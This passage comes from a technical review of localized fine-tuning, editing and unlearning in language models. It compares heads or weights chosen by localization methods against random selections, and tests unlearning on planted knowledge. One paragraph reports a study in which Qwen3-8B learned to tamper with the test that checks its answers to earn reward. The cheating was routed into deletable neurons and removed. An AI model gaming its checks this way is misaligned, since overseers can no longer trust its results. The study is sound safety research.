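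The first stage freezes the model and trains a scaling vector $A_h$ for every head, which multiplies the head's activity entry by entry. A penalty keeps most of the scaling close to zero. This stage then keeps the heads with the largest $\lVert A_h \rVert$ and discards the scaling vectors. The second stage trains an offset $v_h$ for each head kept, so the finished model differs from the original only in these offsets. The main experiments kept 3 per cent of the heads, which meant 16 in Gemma 7B, 32 in Llama 2 7B and 48 in Llama 2 13B.

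The first stage uses a training signal that is closely related to ablation. At the start of training, the gradient with respect to $A_h$ is the head's activity times the gradient at its output. Because setting every entry of $A_h$ to −1 removes the head, the negative sum of this gradient's entries is a first-order estimate of how much ablating the head would raise the training loss. Yin and colleagues use the result of a whole training run instead of this first gradient. They also tried ranking heads by the size of a learned offset, whose initial gradient doesn't include the head's activity.

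The tests covered three tasks, each with at most 500 training examples. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. The questions in MQuAKE, in the form used here, are about what would follow if a given fact were different, and those in CLUTRR are about family relationships. The following accuracies, in per cent, are averages over the three models after training offsets on different sets of heads.

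| Heads that received offsets | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.7 | 22.5 | 63.2 | 38.5 |
| Random | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
| Largest learned offsets | 49.7 | 71.4 | 88.6 | 69.9 |
| Highest probe accuracy | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Largest learned scaling (LoFiT) | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |

Training randomly chosen heads produced 31 of the 35 points that LoFiT gained over the original model. LoFiT's choice of heads added the other four, nearly all on TruthfulQA and MQuAKE. Choosing heads by their learned offsets was hardly better than choosing at random. Yin and colleagues suggest that scaling is the better guide because it can only amplify or suppress what a head already represents, which limits overfitting during head selection.

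They also swapped heads between tasks. This is a stricter control than picking heads at random, because the borrowed heads are known to be useful for something. On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, heads chosen for another task did significantly worse than the task's own, by as much as 10 points, and sometimes worse than random heads. On CLUTRR, the swap made little difference. Choosing heads therefore helps on some tasks, but most of the improvement comes from training the offsets, whichever heads are used.

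When Yin and colleagues raised the share of heads to 10 per cent, LoFiT roughly matched LoRA on these tasks. In Llama 2 7B, LoFiT had about 12,000 trained values in the final model, compared with LoRA's 4.2 million. After training on TruthfulQA, LoFiT also preserved accuracy on three other question sets slightly better than LoRA did. Yin and colleagues compared this last result with other training methods but not with training random heads, so the small number of trained values might explain it just as well as the choice of heads.

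Newer methods choose heads in other ways. To adapt models to languages with little training data, *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) finds a circuit by tracing relevance backwards from the answer, then trains only the heads in it and the normalization layers, about 2.4 per cent of the weights in two Llama models. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) raises a problem for any choice based on the model before training. In four tasks with Mistral-7B, it compares circuits predicted in advance with those of the fully fine-tuned model. Scores computed from the initial weights did not predict how the mechanism would shift during training, but a method that approximates second derivatives came closer.

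### Heads chosen by probes

The heads with the highest probe accuracy in Yin and colleagues' comparison come from an older method. A probe is a small classifier that experimenters train on a model's activity to test whether the activity carries some piece of information. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained one probe for each head of LLaMA-7B to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. Many heads gave results close to guessing, while the best reached 83.3 per cent. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their activity while the model wrote its answer:

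$$z_h \leftarrow z_h + \alpha\, \sigma_h u_h .$$

The direction $u_h$ points from the head's average activity on false answers to its average on true ones. The spread of activity along that direction is $\sigma_h$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised the main score from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always declining to comment.

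Li and colleagues tested whether the direction of steering and the number of heads steered mattered. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5 per cent without steering, 31.2 with random directions, 35.4 with all heads steered, and 42.3 with only the selected heads steered. They didn't try steering random heads, so it is unclear whether the selected heads worked better than the same number of random ones would have.

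A probe alone can't settle this, because it only detects information. A head may carry a clear signal about truth that no later component uses, and a head without such a signal may still be a good place to insert one.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, added the missing comparison with random heads. They selected 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads by probe accuracy and compared them with 16 random sets of the same size, using the standard steering vector for both. Steering the selected heads worked far better ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and steering many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

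The random heads may have failed only because they received poor steering vectors, so the comparison is weaker evidence that the selected heads control truthfulness than it would normally be. The same activity is used to select the heads and to compute their steering vectors. If a head's activity barely differs between true and false answers, its probe is inaccurate, and the difference between its two averages is mostly noise.

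### Giving every place its best edit

To remove this advantage, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit that each set of heads would allow. They paired truthful and false answers to each question and trained with IPO, a method for making a model prefer one answer to another. Its loss, over questions $x_i$ with truthful answers $y_i^+$ and false answers $y_i^-$, is

$$\sum_i \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^- \mid x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right]^2 ,$$

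where $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $\pi$ the edited model's. The loss reaches zero when the edit has multiplied the odds of the truthful answer over the false one by $e^{1/(2\tau)}$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the factor is about 148. Because the target is finite, training doesn't keep pushing the probabilities apart once it gets there.

They first trained a rank-one LoRA correction on the output matrices of all the attention blocks. This gave a nearly ideal combination of truthful and informative answers, far better than steering, and they took it as the best achievable result. Next they rewrote the correction so that they could confine it to a set $S$ of heads. If $r$ is the residual stream after the attention block, $W_h$ the output matrix of head $h$, and $z$ the activity of all the layer's heads written as one vector, the edit is

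$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (a \cdot z) \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h .$$

Training finds $a$ and the vectors $b_h$. Each $b_h$ acts like a steering vector for its head, and $a \cdot z$ sets its strength at each token. Wang and Veitch used higher learning rates for fewer heads (0.0001 for all heads, 0.0005 for sixteen and 0.002 for one) so that a rate chosen for large edits wouldn't put small ones at a disadvantage.

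With this edit, training only the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training all the heads. Training the random heads often worked as well, including those on which steering had failed. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads drawn at random, and five matched the best achievable result, though none of those five had high probe accuracy.

If those 24 heads are representative, roughly 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would each be enough. Hase and colleagues had already warned that a successful edit doesn't show that its location is necessary or the best option, and here the location was no better than average. The choice of head does matter when the edit is very small, since 19 of the 24 heads fell short of the best result, but probe accuracy didn't identify the better heads.

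The edit is also less local than "a single head" suggests, because the restriction to $S$ applies only to the vectors $b_h$. As Wang and Veitch describe the procedure, $a$ can still read the activity of all 32 heads in the layer, so it has 4,096 entries while $b_h$ has 128. The edit writes to one head, but its strength can depend on activity in the others. The result therefore shows that many heads are good enough places to write a correction, but not that each carries enough information to control truthfulness alone.

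Wang and Veitch conclude that edits alone can't provide evidence of localization for any behaviour. Their counterexample shows that a successful edit isn't sufficient evidence, but not that no behaviour has a special location. An edit that beats well-matched random alternatives would be a kind of evidence that their example lacked. Wang and Veitch accept that there may be useful notions of localization between "an edit here can work" and "this is the only place", but they see none that would apply to a place where edits work no better than at a random one.

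Yin and colleagues found that probe-selected heads beat random ones by almost five points on TruthfulQA, which seems to contradict Wang and Veitch's main results. But those results concern answers that the model writes itself, whereas Yin and colleagues scored TruthfulQA as multiple choice, comparing the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. On multiple choice, Wang and Veitch also found a small advantage for probe-selected heads. Probes learn to separate fixed true and false answers, so the heads they select might well be better places to change the probabilities of such answers. An edit can make a truthful answer more probable than a false one without making the model likely to write either. Yin and colleagues' method, LoFiT, also adds the same offset at every token, while Wang and Veitch's edit can adjust its strength.

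### Random parts also protect other abilities

One reason to train only a few components is that this should leave the model's other abilities intact. A random selection is again needed as a control, to separate the effect of which components are trained from the effect of the amount of training. In *CircuitKIT*, a software toolkit for finding and using circuits, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on yes-or-no questions while allowing only 30 per cent of its weights to change. They selected the weights with three circuit-finding methods and with weight times gradient, and compared each selection with a random 30 per cent.

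Accuracy was 41.3 per cent before training. Training only the selected weights raised it to 65.3–69.7 per cent, training only random weights to 65.7–66.7, and training all weights to 66.3–68.3. Across 16 combinations of selection method and model, accuracy was on average 0.1 points lower with the selected weights than with random ones. Each accuracy comes from 300 questions and a single random seed, so the largest advantage for a selection in Llama, 3.0 points, could easily be due to chance.

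Perplexity on ordinary text followed the same pattern. It was 11.05 in the original model, at most 14.1 after training either the selected or the random weights, and between 14.2 and 22.0 after training everything. Freezing 70 per cent of the model protected its general ability whether the trained weights were selected or random. Researchers who train selected heads to make a model safer need to compare them with random heads before crediting the selection with preserving the model's other skills.

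The same choice made a large difference in pruning. Seth and colleagues removed 30 per cent of the structure of Llama 3.2 3B, keeping the parts that each method ranked highest. Weight times gradient preserved all of the original accuracy, the best circuit method preserved 98.6 per cent, and random removal preserved 51.9 per cent. A ranking that is useless for deciding what to train can therefore still be very useful for deciding what to remove. Training can adapt whatever weights it is allowed to change, but after pruning nothing makes up for a lost part.

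The share of the model that is trained probably matters too. A random 30 per cent of a model is likely to include plenty of weights that suit any task, so a selection method has little room to do better. LoFiT's chosen heads outperformed random ones when it selected 3 per cent of the heads.

### Training the layers that look a fact up

The best evidence for choosing components comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024, published at ICML 2025). Guo, Syed and colleagues edited and removed facts in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. Some facts came from CounterFact, and others were about which of three sports each of 1,567 athletes plays.

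Guo and colleagues compared two definitions of which components are responsible for a fact. Causal tracing and attribution patching select components by their effect on the output. The alternative was to select the MLPs that look the fact up, meaning those that add "basketball" to the model's internal representation of an athlete before later components extract it and turn it into an answer. To find these MLPs for the sports facts, they trained probes on the residual stream after each layer and chose the layers over which probe accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. Li and colleagues also used probes, but they chose the heads where the information was easiest to read, whether or not it originated there.

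Guo and colleagues couldn't use the probes for CounterFact because its answers don't fall into a few classes. Instead, they first found the components that affect the answer directly, which they took to be the extraction mechanism. They then patched the paths from each MLP to that mechanism and chose the MLPs with the largest effects.

The output-traced, lookup and random sets contained the same number of weights. Guo and colleagues trained each set with a loss that rewarded the new answer, correct answers about other facts, and good prediction of ordinary text. They also trained all the MLPs, and the whole model.

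Nearly all these edits worked about equally well on prompts in the training format, but they differed when the format changed. In the test that gave 16 or 64 athletes a new sport, only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other methods by more than 40 percentage points. They also carried over best on CounterFact. However, most of the methods did about equally well when the task was to change the sport of all basketball players to golf.

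A separate experiment made the models unlearn which sport each basketball player plays. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about these players, which should be low, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which should stay high.

| Weights trained | Training format | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
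| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Training the parts chosen by attribution patching failed most clearly. The model never gave the old answer in the training format, but still chose that answer for three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Training the whole model worked much better than training either set of parts chosen by output tracing. Training the lookup MLPs worked better still and did slightly less damage to general knowledge.

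The random set is a poor control in this experiment because unlearning confined to it hardly worked, even in the training format. This may be because of the learning rate. Guo and colleagues searched for good rates for causal tracing, the lookup MLPs and the whole model, but gave the random components the rate chosen for causal tracing. The whole model is a better comparison, and the lookup MLPs have an advantage of 8.6 points over it. Both results are also below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four sports. Every player in this test had the same sport, so a model could score well by learning to avoid the word "basketball".

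### Why the lookup edits lasted longer

Guo and colleagues argue that output tracing favours the extraction components, since these affect the answer most directly. Training them can stop the stored fact from reaching one format of answer while leaving it available through any other route. Changing the lookup stage instead stops the fact from entering the residual stream. Likewise, in the earlier example of a part that passes on another part's signal, the upstream weights were the more precise target.

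The weights in each set support this explanation for attribution patching. In one CounterFact experiment, its set contained 60 per cent of the weights in the extraction MLPs but only 9 per cent of those in the lookup MLPs. The set for causal tracing contained 30 per cent of the extraction MLPs' weights and 36 per cent of the lookup MLPs', so its failures need some further explanation. Training may have relied mainly on the extraction weights in the set, but a check with masks that switch off about six million weights gives little support for this. The mask for causal tracing removed similar shares of the two groups, 0.15 per cent of the extraction MLPs' weights and 0.13 per cent of the lookup MLPs'.

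Guo and colleagues also probed the edited models for the original sport. Probes in early layers still recovered it almost perfectly after edits to output-traced components, but much less often after lookup edits. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because an edit confined to late layers can't change the activity of earlier ones. The result confirms that the old information is still available to other components, but it isn't independent evidence that the lookup layers were the right choice.

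Finally, Guo and colleagues tested relearning by briefly retraining the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes affected by the edits, then testing them on the other half. If an edit had only hidden the old facts, the models should recover some that they weren't retrained on. After edits to causally traced components, accuracy on the untaught half was as high as 63 per cent. After lookup edits, it was about 20 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three sports.

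However, the edits to random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model were, in the study's word, "competitive" with the lookup edits on the relearning test. The test is therefore good evidence that the output-traced components were a bad choice, but much weaker evidence that the lookup MLPs were better than an arbitrary choice. The main evidence for the lookup MLPs is the test that changed the question format, where editing them beat every alternative in all four editing tasks.

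### Immediate success and durability

The studies disagree less once we separate immediate success from durability. Guo and colleagues' basic results, like Wang and Veitch's, show that edits in very different places can produce the wanted answers. Wang and Veitch tested new questions from the same benchmark, but they didn't change the format substantially or retrain the edited models, so their edits to random heads might have been as durable as those to selected heads, or much less so.

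An edit's success immediately after training is likely to be weak evidence that the trained parts cause the behaviour. Training stops when the loss is low, and many different changes to a model can make it low. In the two-weight example, editing either part worked on the original prompt, and the two edits gave different results only on a paraphrase. Neither a training-signal score nor an output-based causal score measures how the model will answer a question in another format or how later retraining will affect the edit.

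The durability results also depended on the test. On CounterFact, relearning recovered no more than 7 per cent of the edited facts wherever the edit had been made, so the test showed no clear difference between the methods. When the edits had changed every basketball player's sport to golf, relearning half of the facts restored the rest completely for every method, because the facts shared one answer and a model could generalize from half of them to the others. Only the test with individually edited athletes distinguished the methods. Comparing random regions with the correct one requires knowing in advance where the knowledge is, but there was no independent way to check that the lookup layers held the facts. A random set might therefore have included some of the right weights.

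## Experiments in which the place of storage is fixed in advance

An edit confined to the weights that a localization method selects can fail for two reasons. The method may have selected the wrong weights, or the right weights may be no better to train than any others. In an ordinary model we can't tell which reason applies, because nobody knows where the knowledge is stored. Several groups have therefore planted knowledge in weights they chose themselves, called the oracle region, and tested whether knowing where the knowledge is helps to remove it.

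### Letting chosen data change only chosen weights

Planting needs only a small change to training. Give each training example $b$ a mask $m_b$, with a 1 for every weight the example may change and a 0 for every other weight. A step of gradient descent then becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_b m_b \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_b ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Ordinary text has a mask of ones. A text that states the planted fact has ones only in the chosen region, so it changes nothing elsewhere, although the model still uses all its weights to predict the text.

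Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a more general version. They multiply the error signal by a chosen factor $\alpha$ on each connection as it travels back through the network:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial \mathcal{L}}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\, \frac{\tilde\partial \mathcal{L}}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v} .$$

Here $u$ runs over the parts of the network that take $v$ as input. Factors of 1 give the ordinary backward pass, and a factor of 0 stops the signal.

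In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed the gradients for 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons after training raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons had also been important for predicting ordinary text. The researchers then trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair it, and retrained it for up to twenty steps on two virology texts. The virology loss remained 0.18 above its original value, while the ordinary loss was only 0.03 above. Nearly all of the lasting increase remained when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation.

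Routing a few words to one region had thus caused knowledge of a broader topic to be stored there. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They propose that once a region contains features useful for a topic, the model also uses them on other texts about that topic. This reduces its errors on those texts, so the other regions have less to learn from them.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, masked the weight gradients directly, as in the first formula. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, confined the updates from biology articles to one attention head and 64 MLP neurons per layer, and then deleted these parts. When they fine-tuned the whole model on a mixture that was half biology, it needed 350 steps to regain the biology loss of an ordinary model. A model that had never seen articles on biology or neighbouring subjects also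 needed 350 steps. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of the unwanted text, needed only 50.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model could also earn its reward by tampering with the test that checks its answers. They added two blocks of new neurons to every MLP and used a monitor that recognized one of several ways of cheating. Flagged attempts updated only one block, which the researchers deleted after training, and the model then hardly ever cheated. To check whether deleting any block would have worked as well, they trained the same two blocks without this routing and made the same deletion. That model cheated in about 22 per cent of its attempts, so the deletion removed the cheating only if training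 had put it in that block.

### Do localization scores find planted knowledge?

Planting also gives localization methods a test with a known answer. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they trained a fresh copy of a model to memorize it by changing a random 1 per cent of the model's value vectors. A value vector is the set of output weights of one MLP neuron. Each localization method then selected 1 per cent of the neurons in every layer. The table gives the percentage of selected neurons whose value vectors had been changed.

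| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 |
| Ablating one neuron at a time | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 |
| Size of the neuron's contribution | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Ablation and gradients did about equally well, and both missed most of the neurons where the sentence had been planted. The learned mask, which is trained to keep the sentence while switching off as many neurons as possible, found far more. Some misses may be harmless, because the benchmark counts every neuron that training was free to change, even those it hardly changed. When the sentence was planted in only 0.1 per cent of the vectors, ablation found 54 per cent of them in GPT-2 small but only 14 per cent in GPT-2 XL. A causal score can therefore be a poor guide to where training stored something,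 even when every neuron is ablated.

Shilov and colleagues used gradients with respect to weights, rather than activity as in integrated gradients, and measured them with the same relative gradient norm as the surgical fine-tuning experiments. They trained a small model on English and Spanish children's stories and confined its knowledge of Spanish to a dedicated region. Spanish text then produced much larger relative gradients in that region than English text did, so the relative gradient norm could detect the planted knowledge.

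However, the two languages produced gradients of similar size in the rest of the model, although those weights seem to have learned very little from Spanish. In a related run, the researchers left 20 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, so 144 million tokens could change any weight. After they deleted the Spanish region, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from one million tokens. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

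### Unlearning in located, planted and random weights

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, 2025) asked whether a correct localization would help at all. (This is not the Lee group that studied surgical fine-tuning.) Their main dataset, TOFU, contains 4,000 question-answer pairs about fictitious authors. The models had to forget 10 per cent of these and retain the rest.

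They began with three existing ways of choosing value vectors in fully trained models. "Activations" ranks each vector by its length times the neuron's average activity. MemFlex computes gradients with wrong answers substituted for the right ones. It selects vectors whose gradient on the forget set is large and points in a sufficiently different direction from the gradient on the retain set. This is a training-signal score with an added test of direction. WAGLE scores a vector $v_i$ by

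$$A_i = \frac{1}{|v_i|} \sum_{j \in v_i} \Big( \theta_j\, \partial_j \mathcal{L}_f - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, \partial_j \mathcal{L}_r\, \partial_j \mathcal{L}_f \Big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_f$ and $\mathcal{L}_r$ are the losses on the forget and retain sets, $|v_i|$ is the number of weights in the vector and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. The first term is weight times gradient, the estimate of a removal effect from the two-weight example. The second penalizes weights where forgetting would interfere with retention.

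Unlearning trades forgetting against retention, so a single score could favour a method merely because of where it stopped. Lee and colleagues therefore mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions and measured every mixture. Their first measure was the area under a curve of forgetting against retention, both based on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. Their second was TOFU's forget quality at the point where general usefulness had fallen by 5 per cent. Forget quality is the logarithm of a p-value from a test that compares the model with one that never saw the forgotten facts, so the best possible value is zero. Higher is better on both measures.

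| Value vectors trained (10%) | Llama 3.1 8B: area | Llama 3.1 8B: forget quality | OLMo 2 7B: area | OLMo 2 7B: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random vectors beat all three methods on both measures in both models, though some of the margins are tiny. WAGLE's area in Llama is within the spread of the random runs. In two further tests, one with 5 per cent of the vectors and one with a different unlearning objective, WAGLE's area was slightly above the random average, but its forget quality was still lower. MemFlex was designed to select LoRA modules and WAGLE to select single weights, so adapting them to value vectors may have weakened them. But WAGLE also failed to beat random selection when Lee and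 colleagues ran it on single weights.

The researchers set each learning rate so that the model forgot nearly everything without collapsing. In the main comparison, the vectors chosen by WAGLE and Activations needed only a sixth of the rate that random vectors did. This suggests that the two methods picked weights in which a small change has a large effect on the answers, as a training-signal score should, but that these weights gave no better balance of forgetting and retention than random ones. With 5 per cent of the vectors, however, WAGLE and the random choice used the same rate.

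These failures could still be due to bad localization, so Lee and colleagues chose where to store the knowledge. They fine-tuned a whole model on only the facts to retain. This model had never seen the facts to be unlearned, so it represented the ideal result of unlearning. They then taught it those facts by changing only a random 10 per cent of its value vectors. To unlearn the facts, they trained either the same vectors or a non-overlapping random 10 per cent.

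They repeated this with four objectives: WGA, NPO, DPO and RMU. WGA directly lowers the probability of the old answers, giving more weight to tokens the model is confident about. NPO also lowers that probability, but with less force as the answers become improbable. DPO teaches the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know". Each cell gives two averages over five seeds, the first for random vectors and the second for planted ones.

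| Model | Objective | Area | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WGA | 0.586 → 0.593 | −10.33 → −10.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NPO | 0.625 → 0.619 | −9.45 → −8.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 0.497 → 0.492 | −13.26 → −13.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 0.506 → 0.502 | −13.75 → −13.64 |
| OLMo 2 7B | WGA | 0.609 → 0.605 | −13.88 → −13.77 |
| OLMo 2 7B | NPO | 0.638 → 0.639 | −14.19 → −14.33 |
| OLMo 2 7B | DPO | 0.561 → 0.568 | −13.62 → −13.52 |
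| OLMo 2 7B | RMU | 0.437 → 0.439 | −12.95 → −13.62 |

The planted vectors did better in nine of the 16 comparisons, about what chance would give, and every p-value was above 0.3. Those p-values come from shuffling points along the mixing curves, and the points aren't independent experiments, so the spread between seeds is a better guide to the uncertainty. Judging by that spread, a single comparison could have missed a difference in area of 0.02 to 0.04. Over all eight comparisons, though, the average difference was less than 0.001. The choice of objective mattered far more. In OLMo 2, the area ranged from 0.44 to 0.64 across objectives. A smaller experiment with synthetic personal records, using NPO, also found no clear difference (0.473 for random vectors and 0.482 for planted ones).

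Unlearning was rather incomplete in all of these results. Even with the best forget quality in the table, −8.56, a statistical test could easily distinguish the model from one that never saw the facts.

### Why random vectors can do the same job

All four objectives let the optimizer choose the weight changes, and it might fail to find the right ones even when the location is correct. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct target in Llama. They trained the chosen vectors to make every MLP's output match its output in the ideal model.

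Training the random vectors reproduced the ideal model's outputs about as well as training the planted vectors, even though the planted vectors should have had a clear advantage. The planted model differs from the ideal one only in those vectors, so returning them to their old values would restore the ideal model exactly, whereas the random vectors generally allow no exact solution.

Some algebra makes this less surprising. If $h_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the change that planting made to its value vector, the planted set $P$ adds $\sum_{i \in P} h_i \delta_i$ to a layer's output. Changes $\delta'_j$ to a random set $R$ cancel this if

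$$\sum_{j \in R} h_j\, \delta'_j \approx - \sum_{i \in P} h_i\, \delta_i$$

on the texts in question. A tenth of the value vectors in Llama 3.1 8B is about 1,400 per layer. If enough of these neurons are active on the same texts as the planted ones, the optimizer can find a combination that works for those texts. It needn't work for others.

This is the override that Hase and colleagues suspected in fact editing. The planted vectors don't change when only random vectors are trained, so the weights that encoded the forgotten facts are still there, with a correction added on top. Ordinary unlearning may leave knowledge behind in the same way, since it hardly alters vectors known to encode particular concepts. Lee and colleagues measured only the balance of forgetting and retention, and didn't run a relearning test, which could have shown whether the correction lasts.

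### LACUNA: planting personal data and trying to recover it

LACUNA, a testbed from July 2026, includes a test of durability. Its developers continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on texts about synthetic people. They gave each group of people a non-overlapping mask covering 5 per cent of the model's weights. With masks of 1 or 2 per cent, the models didn't memorize enough. The tests covered email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers, and the forget and retain sets always contained different kinds of data.

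The developers compared three existing methods with a fourth, OracleGrad, which was given the location of the planted weights. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, edits MLPs in a few early-to-middle layers and restricts its changes so that they don't affect facts it should preserve. MemFlex again uses gradients to choose where to train. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't need a copy of the original model for comparison. OracleGrad raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, changing only the planted weights.

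To measure localization precision, they gave each weight a score $s$ for how much unlearning had changed it, or how far unlearning had reversed the change made by planting. The precision is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{in}} = s_{\text{out}})$$

for a weight picked at random inside the mask and another picked at random outside it. A method that ignores the mask gets 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The developers tried several scores for each method and reported the highest AUC. For email addresses in the smaller model, the results were as follows.

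| Method | Precision (AUC) | Forget-set tokens still correct | Retain-set tokens correct | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% | −1.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.2 |

OracleGrad removed the email addresses most thoroughly and preserved everything it was supposed to. SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of data, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5. However, SimNPO removed phone numbers more thoroughly than OracleGrad in both models.

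OracleGrad cannot change any weight outside the mask, so its precision of 0.915 is more a check on the measure than a finding. The other methods' low scores also need careful interpretation, because LACUNA's masks consist of single weights picked at random. Every large matrix therefore contains roughly the same share of planted weights, and a method that chooses whole layers or modules will score about 0.5 whatever it chooses. The developers also tried masks made of whole attention heads and neurons, and the models memorized about as much with them. Those masks would have been a fairer test of methods that locate components.

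To test durability, the developers briefly fine-tuned each unlearned model on personal data about other people. They then prompted it up to 200 times about each of the 100 people in the forget set and counted the people whose data leaked at least once. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many email addresses, SimNPO fewer and OracleGrad the fewest. SimNPO and OracleGrad were equally robust for phone and driver's licence numbers. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model. Knowing the planted weights therefore clearly helped with some data but not with others.

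### The control that is missing

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from unlearning in the right place, while LACUNA concludes that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. The two results are compatible, because edits in two different places can strike the same balance between forgetting and retention even if one lasts longer. But LACUNA doesn't establish that the choice of place caused the added robustness.

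OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in that it trains the planted weights, trains only 5 per cent of the model, and uses a different objective. LACUNA's experiments, including those in its appendices, never apply OracleGrad's objective to a *random* 5 per cent. Training fewer weights could by itself explain much of OracleGrad's better MMLU result, since it was enough to protect general ability in the CircuitKIT experiments.

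The missing control is easy to run, and *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) applies it to image classifiers that have to forget a class. It compares SalUn, which trains the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set, with random masks of the same size. On CIFAR-10 the two gave similar results with masks covering 10 to 70 per cent of the weights, and on CIFAR-100 neither had a consistent advantage. The study also reports that SalUn's masks overlap with independent random masks exactly as much as chance predicts, but this is not further evidence, because the same is true of any fixed set of weights, however important.

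One experiment could decide between the two interpretations of LACUNA. Experimenters would plant facts in known weights, then unlearn them with a single objective, once by training only those weights and once by training only each of several random sets of the same size. They would tune the learning rate for each set and stop every run at the same levels of forgetting and retention. Then they would unfreeze the whole model and run a relearning test, with separate facts for retraining and testing. If the facts return faster after unlearning in random weights, location matters for durability. If they return equally fast, OracleGrad's robustness must come from its objective or from training so few weights. Lee and colleagues' design already includes every step except the relearning test.

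The outcome is hard to predict. In the relearning test by Guo and colleagues, edits to random components resisted relearning about as well as the lookup edits, even though knowledge left in untouched weights should be easier to recover. Training the planted weights doesn't guarantee erasure either, since the optimizer can change them enough to suppress an answer without returning them to their former values.

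### Does planted knowledge resemble ordinary knowledge?

Ordinary pretraining lets every text change every weight, so a fact may be spread over far more than 5 or 10 per cent of the model. Lee and colleagues chose 10 per cent because their models then learned the facts about as well as when all weights could change. They doubt whether their results carry over to normally trained models. In LACUNA, the models memorized noticeably less with masks than without them.

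How well memorized text can be removed from a model also depends on the kind of text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on children's stories. For some models they repeated 100 of the stories 128 times each, and for others they repeated 100 stories followed by random strings of tokens just as often. They then used integrated gradients to locate the neurons responsible for the repeated text and switched those neurons off. This removed the random strings effectively and did little harm to the model, but it was much less effective on natural stories. Ghosal and colleagues argue that a model memorizes natural text with the same features it uses for language in general, and they prove for a simplified network that gradient descent is biased toward such a solution.

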